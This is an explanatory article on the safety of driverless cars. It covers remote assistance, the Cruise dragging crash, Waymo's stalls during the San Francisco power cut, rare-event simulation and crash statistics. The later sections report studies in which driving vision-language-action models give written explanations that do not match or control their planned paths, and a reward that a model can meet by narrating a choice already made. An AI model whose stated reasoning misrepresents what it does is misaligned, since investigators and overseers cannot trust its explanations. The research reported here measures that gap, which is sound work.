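Once the car has noticed a problem, it may have to bring itself to a minimal risk condition. Despite the name, SAE International doesn't require the risk to be the lowest possible, and a car that stops in a live lane can qualify.

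On a motorway, stopping in a lane may be more dangerous than driving on slowly. At 65 miles per hour, a driver who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard needs about 350 feet to stop. If a driverless car has stopped round a bend with only 250 feet of clear view, the next driver can't avoid it by braking.

To stop somewhere better, the car needs working brakes and steering, a free space, and a correct picture of its surroundings. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their vehicles use remote staff, including what happens when the connection fails. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless lorries, replied that if nobody answered a request, the lorry would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the senator's office, points out that this assumes the vehicle can pull over without guidance.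 This is a good objection, since a car that has asked for help because it doesn't understand the road must rely on the same understanding to find a place to stop.

Waymo's letter to the senator describes a tool for a car that has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained employee can prompt the car to move forward at 2 miles per hour, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

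### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross ahead of them against her signal. She had cleared the Cruise car's lane when oncoming traffic forced her to stop in front of the Nissan. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

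*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses investigations that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct a crash in which one of its robotaxis hit a woman. The car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her with a front wheel, and stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact. A twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. It came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact, with her legs sticking out from under it.

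The car had classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise explained that this led it to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. An error in its map contributed, because the car failed to recognise that it was already in the outermost lane.

The investigators found no broken hardware and no software fault in the usual sense. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but never identified them. The car stopped dragging her because her body resisted its movement and made a wheel spin, which the software treated as a problem with the car's ability to move. Otherwise it might have gone on for up to 100 feet. The car had in effect detected that its motion didn't match its prediction, but only after dragging her for several seconds.

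Remote staff had no chance to prevent this. The car sent them a three-second video, and they connected within five seconds of the impact. They could see the woman on the bonnet and hear the bumps, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a car that has probably just hit someone and then lost track of them should need a person's permission before it moves again. Cruise's consultants conceded that an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without looking.

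The consultants' analysis contradicts Cruise's statement that its car "unavoidably" struck the woman. They calculated that the car would have missed her if it had braked when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. Instead, it sped up slightly. Nearly two seconds before the woman and the Nissan collided, the car had also recorded that their paths were consistent with a collision, but its software didn't account for the possibility of one.

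Waymo, too, designed its cars to pull over after detecting a collision, even if no person has confirmed it. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape in fast traffic, but it could badly hurt someone under the car. Safety depends on whether the car has correctly identified what it hit and where that person or object is now.

### What a remote assistant can do

In SAE's roadworks example, a remote assistant gives a stuck car a new path, and the car drives it by itself. Waymo's service works similarly. The car sends a request, and the system matches it with an available agent trained for that kind of question. The agent might check whether a passenger has left the cabin dirty or suggest a path round an obstacle. The car can reject the suggestion or delay following it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it.

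Koopman sets four conditions for this arrangement to be safe. The car has to detect when to request help. The assistant has to understand the situation, which may mean looking at what happened before the request, because the car may have passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back or may have a person under its wheels. The assistant also needs enough time and enough control over the car to solve the problem. Finally, the company has to keep dangerous mistakes by its assistants to an acceptable level, since the car can't always catch them.

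In the Cruise crash, the first and third of these failed. The car didn't ask before moving, and the staff connected too late to stop it. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, federal transport investigators at the NTSB have since found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The car could reject advice, but that didn't prevent the error. If a car has to ask whether a bus has finished loading, it has little basis for overruling the answer.

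Koopman goes too far when he says that every incident in the news is a failure of one of his four conditions. When Cruise's car ran into the back of a bus, no one could have advised it in time, however quickly it requested help. Remote assistance is useful when a car has time to wait, and Waymo says it did not design its own service to help cars avoid collisions in real time.

Tesla gives its remote staff more power. They can advise the car, change its path, or nudge it forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they can take direct control, which is remote driving in SAE's terms, starting from a standstill and driving at no more than 10 miles per hour. This could let staff move a car that is blocking a junction without waiting for someone to arrive, but it makes the quality of the connection much more important.

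### How much help the cars need

The letters to Markey, with follow-up answers in his office's report, give some idea of how the companies' arrangements differ.

| Company | Can a remote person drive the vehicle? | One-way transmission delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | 150 milliseconds from US centres, 250 from abroad (medians) |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
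| Zoox | No | 333 milliseconds at worst |
| May Mobility | No | 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed |

Markey's office treats the delays as a serious danger and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe. That limit doesn't easily apply to remote assistance, where the car keeps driving itself. Waymo says the whole exchange, including the agent's thinking time, takes "a matter of seconds" on average. At 25 miles per hour, a car travels about 9 feet in 250 milliseconds but more than 180 feet in five seconds. The time an agent takes to look and decide therefore matters much more than the delay added by the distance to the Philippines, where about half of Waymo's agents work.

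The agents' training is a fairer concern. Agents in the Philippines need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Waymo says it trains them in local road rules and reserves the most complex emergencies for staff in the United States.

In February Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time and a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent. Not all the cars are on the road at once, however, and Waymo keeps the actual ratio confidential. The fleet has also grown. The recalls in November covered 4,488 cars, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that Waymo was deploying cars to 15 American cities.

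All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often remote staff step in, and the rate is hard to estimate from staffing. Four million miles a week is about 24,000 miles an hour. If each answer took a minute and all 70 agents worked without a pause, they could answer 4,200 requests an hour, or about one for every six miles driven. The real rate could be anywhere below that, and cars also send requests that nobody needs to answer.

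Waymo argues that the raw number would be misleading because the car resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an agent replies, and says that requests per mile have fallen. Both claims may be true, but they don't justify withholding the proportion of requests in which an agent's answer changed what the car did. That figure, which Markey asked for too, would show how much the cars depend on people. It would also help establish whether the car and its assistant together are safe enough, which Koopman (2026) considers the real question in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*.

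California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, counts a "stoppage event" whenever a driverless car stops for at least two minutes and can't proceed without outside help. Waymo claims confidentiality for the figures in its quarterly reports. California's Department of Motor Vehicles also has rules on training remote staff. Senator Edward J. Markey plans a federal bill that would go further, according to his office. It would set standards for remote assistants' location and qualifications, limit delay, and require reporting.

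### When many cars ask at once

Waymo did release its stoppage figures for one day, Saturday 20 December 2025, when San Francisco had a power cut. In a filing to the commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more.

After the power failed, Waymo's cars had driven past dark traffic lights since noon without notable problems, but at about 5 p.m. their requests for confirmation rose far above the usual volume. Cars waiting for an answer stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. Fortune (2025) describes a passenger whose car stopped without warning at a dark junction, a minute from his destination.

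A small excess of requests can produce a long queue. Suppose 70 agents each answer a request every 30 seconds, or 140 a minute in total. If 150 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and each new one waits about two minutes. The stationary cars slow traffic, which can create new situations in which other cars need help. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that robotaxis also blocked one another. An agent who deals with one car at a time may not be able to clear such a jam.

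Waymo says the 1,593 stops include some caused by ordinary congestion and erratic behaviour by other drivers, as well as those involving dark signals, and that more than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. Someone had to retrieve the other cars. The percentage doesn't show how long the cars blocked the road, and Waymo declined to give that information when the city's supervisors asked for it at a hearing in March.

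Hundreds of cars had been asking people about the same fact. Once one agent knew that the power was out in a district, the other cars there needed that information more than separate answers. Waymo's main correction is that it can now mark a region as having a power cut, which gives cars there less reason to ask. An alert also warns staff of a sudden rise in questions about dead traffic lights.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars will now cross such junctions "more decisively". Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early days, and reducing them gives people fewer chances to catch a mistake. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* describes this as a hard choice between being cautious, which risks blocking traffic, and driving through so that others can move. Neither moving nor waiting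 is a safe default, since the Cruise car should have waited for a person and many of the cars in the power cut waited too long for one.

The correction probably makes another power cut easier to handle. It would help less in an earthquake, when one car might meet a fallen wall, another a crack in the road and a third a crowd walking in the street. Those cars would need separate answers at the same time. Koopman urges companies to plan for such surges, including how to find enough staff.

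### In the way of emergency crews

A car that stops when it reaches its limit can block emergency vehicles. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the commission its stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" during the power cut. That seems accurate as a count, but the obstructions were serious. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transport authority, reports that at least three Waymos hindered emergency services that day, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the electricity substation that had caused the power cut.

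(SFCTA also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area, that figure probably counts stops.)

Staff or emergency crews had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, including at least two that first responders moved. City officials told the March hearing that clearing the cars was not their job, and Waymo agreed that it relied too much on first responders. The company has trained more than 25,000 of them to deal with its cars. The training helps when a car blocks the road, but it also makes the police and fire services part of Waymo's fallback.

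Cars have also obstructed emergency crews when the power was on. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation in which Austin city leaders said Waymos had got in the way of emergency operations, including the response to a mass shooting in March 2026. San Francisco officials told CNN that police officers frequently answer calls to help stalled robotaxis. Waymo replied that such incidents occur in a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

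The fraction is the right measure for a passenger choosing between taxis, but a fire chief cares more about how many streets are blocked and how quickly someone at the company answers the phone. During the power cut, the surge in requests also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for first responders. The officials at the hearing said one response took almost an hour. A shortage of remote staff can therefore leave a car stuck and also make it harder for anyone else to get it moved.

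### Keeping cars away from trouble

A company can also shrink the operating domain so that its cars reach their limits less often, as Waymo did when it kept them off flood-prone fast roads in April 2026 and off all motorways in November. A company can impose such a restriction within hours, before its engineers understand the fault, and the restriction doesn't depend on the car detecting anything unusual. These are strong reasons to use one when a fault endangers road workers.

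Trips take longer when the car avoids motorways. A 15-mile trip to an airport takes 15 minutes by motorway at 60 miles per hour, but 45 minutes on city streets at an average of 20. The car is also busy for three times as long, so the same fleet can carry fewer people. In May, Waymo suspended motorway service in the San Francisco Bay Area and three other places, and passengers who relied on it had to accept a slower ride or find another one. If they chose a human driver on the motorway, they still faced some of the risk.

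Restricting robotaxis in bad weather causes a different problem, because it removes the service when walking or waiting for a bus is at its worst. If the weather turns bad, a blind passenger who arrived by robotaxi may have no way home except a human-driven taxi, if one is available.

Keeping cars out of a district is also easier than withdrawing them from it. When Waymo suspended its service during the power cut, hundreds of cars were already on the streets. The company had them pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. It had already started recalling some of them at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power. Withdrawing a fleet in the middle of the day means many cars must perform the fallback at once, on roads that may already be jammed.

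Since July 2026, California has also let the authorities shrink the domain by declaring an emergency area that driverless cars must avoid. The police can also issue citations to the companies that operate the cars. Maxwell and the reports linked there describe both powers. An order to avoid the area could have kept robotaxis away from the substation fire if the company had received it and passed it on to the cars within minutes.

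## Training and testing for situations hardly ever seen

To make cars better at handling trouble, rather than just keep them away from it, developers need examples of situations that the cars have hardly ever met. They can search recordings of past driving for these examples, build them in simulation, or simulate traffic in which dangerous events happen far more often than on real roads. Some developers also hope that a model that reasons in words will need fewer examples.

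### Searching recordings for rare moments

Most recorded driving is routine. Driving straight and making regular turns account for about 90 per cent of manoeuvres in nuScenes, a widely used public dataset, according to *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026). A fleet also records far more than people could watch, so developers need software to pick out the clips worth reviewing.

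In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a general-purpose AI model to help find long-tail situations. They cut recordings from Motional, a driverless-car company whose engineers had already done some filtering, into 30-second clips. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each clip from its front-camera video, on a scale from 1 for routine driving to 10 for very difficult or rare situations. Human experts reviewed the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed about 82 per cent of them as long-tail situations. The experts marked the moment when the car had to make a decision and kept the ten seconds on either side. This produced 20,000 clips from several American cities.

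The 82 per cent measures how often a high score was right. It doesn't show how many rare moments the model scored 4 or lower, because nobody reviewed the clips with those scores. Someone would have to watch a random sample of them to find out.

The selection rule may also leave out the most useful failures. A clip qualified only if something unusual made the car change its behaviour, for example by braking or changing lanes. This sensibly excludes a strange costume on a distant pavement. But if a car fails to recognise a "ramp closed" sign and drives past it at a steady speed, the clip might not qualify. The method is better at finding situations that a driver noticed and dealt with than ones that a car missed.

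Wagner and colleagues recorded 1,000 scenarios over two years for a smaller collection, KITScenes LongTail. It focuses on road closures, accidents, construction zones, darkness, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 kilometres per hour. Each scenario comes with six camera views and an instruction, such as to overtake a truck.

Researchers often score a planned path by how far it lies from the one the human driver took, which penalises a car for passing an obstacle safely on the other side. KITScenes instead compares the plan with several possible paths. A plan like the expert's earns 10 points, the right path at the wrong speed earns 7, and a reasonable path that ignores the instruction earns 4. Leaving the road earns 1 and crashing earns 0. A plan in the top three groups loses up to two points if it is jerky or winding.

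Even with better searching, recordings contain only what happened in front of a camera, and they can't show what would have happened if the car had acted differently.

### Building rare scenes in simulation

In February, Waymo (2026) announced a world model, a neural network that generates what a car's sensors would pick up as the car moves through a scene. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo then trained it to produce lidar data (distance measurements from lasers) as well as camera images. Because Genie 3 was trained on much more than driving, the world model can depict things that Waymo's fleet has never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

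An engineer can start from a recorded drive, an ordinary dashcam video or a written description, then change the weather, the road layout or the movements of other road users. The simulated car can also take a different route from the real one. Waymo uses this to check, for instance, whether a car that gave way could safely have gone ahead. Simulators that only reconstruct recorded images tend to become unrealistic when the car strays far from the original route, because no camera recorded the scene from there. Waymo says its model stays realistic in such cases, but it gives no figures for how closely the simulation matches reality.

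One of Waymo's generated examples shows a cul-de-sac under flood water, with furniture floating in it. Two months later, one of its cars failed to stop for a flooded road, which led to a recall. The example doesn't show that Waymo had trained its cars on similar floods. Even a developer that can generate a flood still has to decide what the car should do there and check that it does so on other flooded roads.

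Ghosh and colleagues build their construction-zone simulations from real dashcam videos. In video from a single camera, a small, near object can look the same as a large, distant one, so their software, Dash2Sim, matches each video with Google Street View images taken at known positions. This gives the scene's true size and location. Dash2Sim then finds the cones, barrels and vehicles, places them in three dimensions, and adds the lanes from a public map.

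Nobody could check 2.7 million object positions by hand, so the researchers replayed the human driver's path through each reconstructed scene. None of the drivers had an incident on the real road, so if one hits something or leaves the road in the replay, the reconstruction or the map is probably wrong. Just over half of the 4,244 scenes passed this check.

This check is clever and takes little effort, but it may favour easier construction zones. If a crew sends traffic across ground that the map doesn't show as road, the human driver's path could score badly even in a perfect reconstruction. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a low score doesn't prove a scene is faulty.

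### Simulated traffic and real traffic

A simulation can be wrong about how a scene looks, how the car moves or how other people respond to it. In Ghosh and colleagues' results, one learned planner collided in 52 per cent of the scenes when the surrounding vehicles repeated their recorded movements, but in 39 per cent when those vehicles adjusted their speed to the traffic ahead. Some of the extra collisions with the recorded movements were presumably with vehicles whose drivers would have braked in real life. Neither figure necessarily holds in real traffic, where people also wave, hesitate and misjudge.

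The chip company NVIDIA tests its driving models in a simulator that generates camera images, so the tests include perception errors. In the tests that its paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes, however, other road users followed their recorded paths regardless of what the car did. NVIDIA also excluded any event in which the car had strayed more than four metres from the recorded route. This avoids blaming the car for errors caused by faulty images, but it could remove some of the worst driving from the results.

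There is no agreed standard for judging whether an artificial scenario is good enough. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving*, reviewed 31 studies and found thin coverage of particular operating domains and no common measures of quality. They also warn that a language model may describe a scenario that reads well but requires a vehicle to make physically impossible movements.

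### Making rare events common and correcting for it

A simulation that faithfully copies ordinary traffic produces dangerous events as rarely as ordinary traffic does. Testers can make these events more frequent, but the car's crash rate in the simulation will then be far too high. Importance sampling, a long-established statistical technique, corrects for this by weighting each simulated event by its true probability divided by its probability in the simulation.

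Suppose another driver cuts in and brakes hard on one trip in a million, and the simulator makes this happen on one trip in 100. Each simulated trip with this event gets a weight of 1/1,000,000 divided by 1/100, or 1/10,000. In 100,000 simulated trips, the event occurs about 1,000 times. If the car crashes in 200 of them, those crashes count as 200/10,000, or 0.02 of a crash. Dividing by 100,000 trips gives an estimate of one such crash in 5 million trips.

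That is the right answer, since the event occurs once in a million trips and one occurrence in five ends in a crash. A faithful simulation would need about a billion trips to produce the same 200 crashes. (Trips without the event get a weight of about 1.01, which matters only if the car crashes on one of them.)

The correction is accurate only if it uses the right real-world probability. If drivers actually cut in like this once in 100,000 trips, the car will crash ten times as often as estimated, and running more simulations won't reveal the mistake. The estimate also leaves out any event that the simulator can't produce, however deadly.

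The method also works badly if the simulator makes a hazard rarer than it is in real life. Suppose a second hazard also occurs on one in a million real trips, but the simulator produces it once in 100 million. Each simulated occurrence would then count as 100. Most runs of 100,000 trips would miss the hazard and make the car look safer than it is.

Real traffic is harder than this example because many vehicles are making decisions all the time, and someone has to choose which of them should do something dangerous, and when. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to make that choice. Earlier methods had worked mainly for short scenes with few vehicles.

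The research team included Liu and Feng, who later wrote about the curse of rarity. To get round that problem, the team removed the moments when no crash was close from the training data. In one experiment, this discarded 99.3 per cent of the time steps. The network trained on the rest learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the steps made no progress.

In the finished simulation, the surrounding cars mostly behave like human drivers, but occasionally one makes a dangerous move with a known probability. In tests on 400-metre stretches of a two-lane motorway, the automated car crashed about once in 300 tests, compared with once in 6 million in simulated normal traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the tests. The new method needed about 91,000 tests, or 23,000 miles of simulated driving, to reach a precision that would otherwise have taken 190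 million tests and 47 million miles.

Crashes were therefore about 20,000 times as common, but the number of tests fell only by a factor of about 2,100. The reduction was smaller because the crashes had unequal weights, so the estimate depended more on some than on others.

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average the estimates match the results in simulated normal traffic. They built that traffic from records of human driving, which may not show how people behave around a driverless car. The dangers in their tests were manoeuvres by other vehicles, so a car could do well in the tests and still fail at the closed lanes and hand signals that led to Waymo's recalls.

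They also put a real car on two test tracks, where it drove among simulated vehicles. This tested the car's steering and brakes without endangering anyone, but its sensors didn't have to detect real traffic.

Later researchers have used language models to generate hazards that nobody put in the simulator. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes such a system for autonomous machines in general. One language model reads the machine's safety requirements and a description of its surroundings, then writes a scenario. A second model criticises it, and the revised version runs in simulation. If the scenario exposes a weakness, the system tries similar ones, and it also explores new kinds. The whole system runs on a laptop, so a small company could afford it.

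This kind of search produces a list of failures and the conditions that trigger them. It can't produce a crash rate by itself, because nobody knows the true probability of a scenario that a language model generated. Engineers can still fix the failures it finds, but they need something like Feng and colleagues' method to estimate how much safer the repairs made the car.

### Models that reason in words

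When a ball rolls into the street, a human driver expects that a child may follow. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that the main obstacle to driverless cars is shifting from perception to reasoning. Language models have learned a lot of this kind of everyday knowledge from text, so developers have built vision-language-action models, which take in camera images, write a short description of the situation and plan a path.

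NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 receives images from two front cameras and the car's recent motion. It writes a short explanation of its decision, such as moving right to avoid construction barriers, and then plans the next six seconds of driving. NVIDIA first trained it to imitate recorded driving, drawn from a collection of 80,000 hours in 25 countries. NVIDIA then trained it on clips with written explanations that linked each decision to something visible in the scene. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for explanations that another AI model rated highly, for paths that matched the explanations, and for smooth paths without collisions.

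On difficult recorded scenes, training with explanations reduced the average error of the model's best path from 0.99 to 0.87 metres. The car left the road in 11 per cent of 75 simulated 20-second scenarios, compared with 17 per cent for a version without reasoning. NVIDIA also reports a 25 per cent fall in close encounters, but the rate fell from 4 to 3 per cent, which is well within the margin of error.

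NVIDIA then used the model to drive a test car in city traffic and says that nobody had to intervene, but doesn't give the distance. The drive is good evidence that the model can run fast enough in a real car, but weak evidence about safety.

Time limits how much the model can reason. It takes 99 milliseconds to produce a plan, including 70 to generate roughly 40 word fragments. At 65 miles per hour, the car travels about 7 feet in those 70 milliseconds. Generating a paragraph of careful reasoning would take much longer, and Yu and colleagues consider the conflict between slow deliberation and fast control unresolved.

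A larger successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 32 billion parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns. NVIDIA presents it largely as a tool for data centres, where it can label clips and train smaller models for use in cars. NVIDIA (2026) launched it in June along with software that trains driving models on the consequences of their own decisions in simulation. This could correct a weakness of imitation, which gives a model little practice in recovering from mistakes the human driver never made.

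### When the words and the driving disagree

Wagner and colleagues tested whether the paths such models plan match the explanations they generate. Their measure, semantic reasoning-action coherence, covers four steering and speed actions in each scenario. Software matches the wording of the explanation to a standard list of actions, such as slowing down or steering left. It then works out from the planned path which actions the car would take. The score is the share of actions that agree, and a scenario is fully coherent only if all four do.

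| Model | Fully coherent scenarios | Disagreements in which the stated actions scored better | Driving score, own path | Driving score, stated actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 38% | 5.06 | 4.69 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 46% | 4.69 | 4.30 |
| OneVL | 39% | 80% | 3.91 | 4.42 |
| AutoVLA | 29% | 86% | 3.13 | 3.90 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 76% | 3.65 | 4.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 61% | 4.05 | 4.10 |
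| Molmo2-ER | 3% | 80% | 2.15 | 3.49 |

The first four models in the table are specialised for driving. Across all ten models in the study, stated and planned actions disagreed in 50 to 97 per cent of scenarios. In one example, the stated action is to slow down and steer left because the right side of the lane is closed, but the planned path goes straight on at the same speed.

Full coherence is a strict test because all four actions must agree. For Alpamayo 2, 56 per cent of individual actions agreed, and if each agreed independently at that rate, all four would agree in only about 10 per cent of scenarios. Even so, an explanation that is wrong about nearly half of what the car will do is a poor guide to its behaviour.

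Eight of the ten models scored higher when simple software carried out their stated actions instead of the path they had planned, so the stated actions were the better plan. The two Alpamayo models, the best planners in the study, did worse this way. They don't follow their stated reasoning either, but for them that is usually an advantage.

The written reasoning also seems to have little influence on the path. When Wagner and colleagues hid the reasoning from the part of Alpamayo 2 that plans the path, its score barely changed, and its paths remained largely sensible when they made the text nonsensical. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), Manalu, Wazir and colleagues changed the meaning of the text, for example by replacing a decision to stop for a pedestrian with a statement that the way was clear. In all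 four models they tested, this moved the path much less than blanking out the cameras did. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports nearly identical paths after researchers inserted reasons for emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration into the same scene.

A car that ignores false text may still be driving well. If the text describes a clear road but the camera shows a pedestrian, the car should go by the camera. The experiments cast more doubt on the idea that the text explains the driving than on the driving itself. An investigator who reads the text after a crash may learn what the model could describe, but not why the car acted as it did.

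*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, notes that some systems produce written reasoning and a path from the same visual information without making the path depend on the reasoning, so both can be correct even though neither caused the other. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), Gammelli and Pavone had people evaluate a driving model's reasoning and found that better reasoning didn't consistently lead to better paths. Their training method made the reasoning only 4 per cent more faithful than the best existing alignment method did.

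NVIDIA had already tried to tie Alpamayo-R1's reasoning to its driving. It rewarded the model when the two agreed, which raised consistency from 0.62 to 0.85 on NVIDIA's own measure and data. But a model can earn that reward by describing the path it would have chosen anyway, so the higher score doesn't show that the reasoning controls the car.

In the KITScenes tests, each model makes a plan from a recording of a real scene, but the car never carries out the plan and other road users never react to it. NVIDIA says that tests of this kind are no longer enough for reasoning models. Wagner and colleagues compared their driving score with results from a simulator in which the car does move, and found a correlation of 0.59. That is much stronger than the correlation for the usual distance measure, but a model could still score well on the recordings and drive badly.

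### More data or better reasoning

Some researchers expect to handle rare situations mainly by collecting more examples, and others by building models that need fewer. NVIDIA's experiments with a small version of its model seem at first to favour better models. Increasing the training set from 100,000 to 500,000 clips reduced the average path error by 13 per cent, but a further increase to 2 million reduced it by less than 1 per cent. A model with 14 times as many parameters had an error 11 per cent lower.

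But these figures are weak evidence of how the models handle rare situations. The test covered driving in general, so a large improvement in one scene out of 10,000 would hardly change the average. NVIDIA also kept the amount of training fixed, so the model with 2 million clips had less time to learn from each.

Ghosh and colleagues found that the layout of construction zones was the main difficulty for learned planners, and they suggest training the planners on a better selection of rare zones. Ordinary driving would add few such zones, but developers could find many by searching recordings or create them in a simulator.

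The case for reasoning rests partly on KITScenes, where Alpamayo 2 scored 5.06 and the best model without reasoning scored 3.52. But AutoVLA, which does reason, scored lower than two of the three models that don't. The models also differ in size and training data, so Alpamayo 2's lead can't be credited to reasoning alone. General knowledge alone wasn't enough to match Alpamayo 2. GPT-5.6 Luna, a general model with no special training for driving, scored about 4, though stronger general models now exist.

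A fairer comparison keeps the model the same and changes only the reasoning. Wagner and colleagues found that removing the written reasoning while the model plans makes little difference. Yet Huang and colleagues found that training a model on reasoning labels improved its planning even when it wrote nothing while driving. The most likely explanation is that the labels help during training by showing the network which things in a scene mattered. In that case, reasoning is partly a way to learn more from each rare clip, and the two sides of the dispute disagree less than they seem to.

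Good labels are hard to produce, however. Huang and colleagues gave Gemini the car's next action and had it write the explanations, so the explanations justify a known decision and may not describe how the driver made it. Human experts agreed with 85 per cent of these labels before correction, and with 76 per cent of the labels on what would have happened if the car had acted differently.

Better training may also fail to remove a mistake that a model has already learned, as Koopman suspects happened with some of Waymo's faults. In an end-to-end network, the mistake is spread over a vast number of parameters that also produce the good driving, so correcting it may change other behaviour too.

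NVIDIA reduced the rate of close encounters on recorded scenes from 6.2 to 3.7 per cent by adding a penalty for collisions to the last stage of training, with only a slight loss in accuracy and consistency. Training can therefore make a general fault less common, but this doesn't show that engineers can remove a particular one, such as entering a lane closed with cones.

Engineers can't fix current models by finding and correcting the faulty step in their written reasoning, because that reasoning doesn't control the path. In Wagner and colleagues' alternative, the model chooses the actions and conventional software carries them out. This would restore the connection between reasoning and path, but it made the best planners worse. In Ghosh and colleagues' construction zones, another hybrid of learning and rules did best, though it still didn't do well.

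All these results come from recordings or simulation, except those from NVIDIA's drive in city traffic and Feng and colleagues' track tests. Waymo has driven enough real miles to test the methods properly. It could count how many construction zones its cars pass correctly and how many they enter by mistake, before and after training on simulated zones. Its announcement of the world model doesn't include such a comparison.

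## What the crash record shows and what it cannot show

Simulations and recordings can't show how safe a driverless car is in traffic. Waymo is the only American company that publishes its driverless mileage, so it is the only one whose crash rate outsiders can calculate. In September 2026 Waymo released results for more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June. Counting crashes regardless of fault, it reported 82 per cent fewer with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or a death.

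The 95 per cent reduction is based on very few crashes. Waymo says its cars had 55 fewer serious crashes than expected, which works out at 3 crashes when 58 were expected.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
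| Injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85 to 97% |

The intervals account for chance in Waymo's own counts but not for uncertainty in the human rates. The newest peer-reviewed study, by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025), covers only 56.7 million miles, but its results are similar. Waymo summarises them as 92 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer at intersections.

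### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Until 2025, Waymo had to report almost any contact to NHTSA, while human drivers often don't report minor crashes. Comparing the two sets of records directly would therefore make Waymo look much worse than it is, so the company focuses its comparisons on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags.

Waymo bases its human benchmark on police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates from the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out motorways. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. The rate per driver is the fair comparison for a fleet whose cars nearly always collide with somebody else's.

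Dense districts have more crashes per mile, so Waymo weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there. It also raises the injury benchmark to allow for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to police, so every 68 reported crashes count as 100. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74 per cent instead of 82. The weighting by district seems to matter more, at least in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, or about 4.6 before the correction. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body, found a rate of only 1.27 for human drivers there in *Rise of the machines*, using the whole urban region, suburbs included.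 Waymo drives mostly in the dense parts, so its benchmark is probably more accurate for its own cars, but the gap shows how much the benchmark depends on the area chosen.

Without either adjustment, the comparison is less favourable to Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found 1.49 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers across all the cities they studied, while Waymo's latest rate is 0.67. That would still be 55 per cent lower, although the years and the mix of cities differ.

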